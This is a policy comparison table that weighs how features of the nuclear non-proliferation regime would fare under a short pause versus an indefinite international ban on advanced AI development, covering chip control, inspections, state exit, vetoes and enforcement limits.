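| Feature of the nuclear regime | Short pause | Indefinite ban |
|---|---|---|
| Control of one scarce material | Weakened: chips are scarce but already widely used | Lost, unless research almost stops |
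| Inspectors deal with governments | Mostly kept | Weakened: foreign officials question researchers and may sit in companies |
| Only governments punish people and firms | Kept | Kept, though some governments have no independent courts |
| States can refuse or leave | Weakened: outsiders cannot buy chips | Lost for most states, which must give up their chips and may face attack |
| Rivals can block the enforcer | Weakened: only the United States and China have a veto | Weakened further: either can use force without the other's vote |
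| Mandate limited to one subject | Kept | Weakened: it covers teaching and publishing, and officials can move the line |
| Enforcer cannot enlarge its powers alone | Weakened, but the powers expire | Lost: two governments can amend the treaty for everyone |
| Ordinary people rarely meet inspectors | Mostly kept, though data centres hold their records | Weakened, and lost if home computers become powerful enough |
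| The regime can survive a failure | Partly kept: a small violation costs some time | Lost, if one violation could be fatal |
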